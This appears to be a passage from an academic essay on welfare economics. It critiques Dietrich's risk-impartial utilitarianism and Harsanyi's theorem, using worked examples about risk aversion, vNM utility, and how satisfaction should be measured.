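If someone has γ = 3 and x is income as a multiple of the reference income, then U = (1 − x⁻²)/2, which approaches 1/2 as income grows. Welfare can rise without limit only if 1 + ρU approaches zero as U approaches 1/2, so ρ must be −2 and W = ln x. Dietrich's assumptions therefore lead to the first column of the table above, and they give logarithmic welfare for every constant γ. A person then dislikes risk in welfare if γ is above 1 and likes it if γ is below 1. Clara, whose γ is 1/2, would count as liking risk in welfare even though she refuses every fair bet on income.

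This changes the meaning of Harsanyi's theorem. His observer adds up vNM utilities, and if people dislike risk in welfare, each utility is a concave function of welfare. The observer therefore gives extra weight to people who are badly off, which philosophers call prioritarianism rather than utilitarianism. Suppose two people both have γ = 3. Total welfare is the same whether both have $40,000 or one has $20,000 and the other $80,000, but Harsanyi's total is much higher when they have equal amounts.

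A utilitarian who adds up welfare instead must decide how to treat risk. Suppose one coin toss will set everyone's income at either $20,000 or $80,000, and everyone has γ = 3. Each person finds the toss as good as a sure $27,400. A society that maximised expected total welfare would value the toss at $40,000, so it would choose the toss over a sure $30,000 for everyone, even though everyone would prefer the sure income. Dietrich objects to this neutrality toward risk in welfare in Harsanyi's argument. His alternative, risk-impartial utilitarianism, applies people's average attitude to risk to society's total welfare.

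The alternative seems too cautious when people share a risk. With two people, the toss would be worth $23,800 each to society, well below the $27,400 that either of them would accept in its place. With a hundred people, the figure is about $20,070, barely above the worst result. This happens because total welfare varies more in a larger population, while the attitude to each unit of variation stays the same. Applying the risk attitude to average welfare instead would remove the problem in this example.

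According to Dietrich, Pietro Cibinel argued in 2025 that vNM utility combines welfare with an attitude to risk in welfare. Cibinel also defends a "risk priority view", which resembles a form of prioritarianism that ties the extra weight for the badly off to people's attitudes to risk. If that weight exactly matches those attitudes, society adds up vNM utilities, as Harsanyi wanted, but for a different reason.

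### Evidence or stipulation

Assuming a constant risk attitude rules out Omar. His vNM function is ln c, which has no upper or lower limit, whereas a vNM function that is exponential in satisfaction always has a limit on one side. Under both theories he must therefore be described as having logarithmic satisfaction, which makes him the same as Ruth. If his satisfaction rose evenly with dollars and his attitude were constant, he would mark down a toss between $120,000 and $180,000 by $10,000, as he does the toss between $20,000 and $80,000. Omar as first described marks it down by only about $3,000.

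Dietrich also considers other forms of constancy, including a constant attitude to proportional changes in welfare. If Omar has this attitude, the corresponding formula makes his welfare proportional to money. Dietrich rejects this form because a person's attitude to gaining or losing a given amount of welfare would then vary with their situation. But someone who always responds the same way to a 10% loss of welfare also seems to have a stable character. Omar's choices among gambles are consistent with both forms, so they are not evidence for either one.

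Even more strangely, the assumption about arbitrarily good situations makes the welfare a poor person gains from a pay rise depend on attitudes to gambles over trillions of dollars, which nobody will ever face. If the person with γ = 3 keeps that value at ordinary incomes but has a γ that falls smoothly to 1 above a trillion dollars, their utility has no upper limit, so Dietrich's formula gives ρ = 0. Welfare at ordinary incomes then changes from ln x to the much more curved −1/(2x²), apart from scale and origin. The income halfway between $20,000 and $80,000 in welfare drops from $40,000 to $27,400.

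Sure choices over time can be used to check Dietrich's method, but the two can disagree. Edith's choices between sure plans imply a cube root if yearly satisfactions add up, while Dietrich's method gives a logarithm. The two agree only when ψ = 1. Dietrich could reply that the welfare of a life is not the sum of the welfare of its years. This reply can't be refuted with sure choices, because they reveal only a ranking. Ruth ranks sure two-year plans by ln c₁ + ln c₂, but c₁ × c₂ gives the same ranking. If the product measured her satisfaction, she would be averse to risk in satisfaction.

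The same problem applies to the yardstick. Given a real good, an experimenter could test whether it combines additively with money and whether it leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged, so those assumptions are open to evidence. But it remains a stipulation that the resulting sum measures satisfaction and not merely the order of sure choices. *Foundations of Risk Aversion* (2016) took a more modest approach and defined the scale ordinally. An order of outcomes is enough to compare the caution of two people who share it, but it gives no meaning to average satisfaction, so it cannot show whether either person is neutral to risk.

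Friedman and Savage's followers can reply that if two people make identical choices, there is nothing further to measure. This reply is strong when γ = 3, where the two descriptions agree about every gamble on income. It is weaker for Ruth and Omar, who choose differently between sure plans. An economist can record this difference as ψ and use it to predict saving without mentioning satisfaction. But a government that wants to know how much an extra dollar would benefit each of them needs more than that prediction, and must defend whatever scale it uses.
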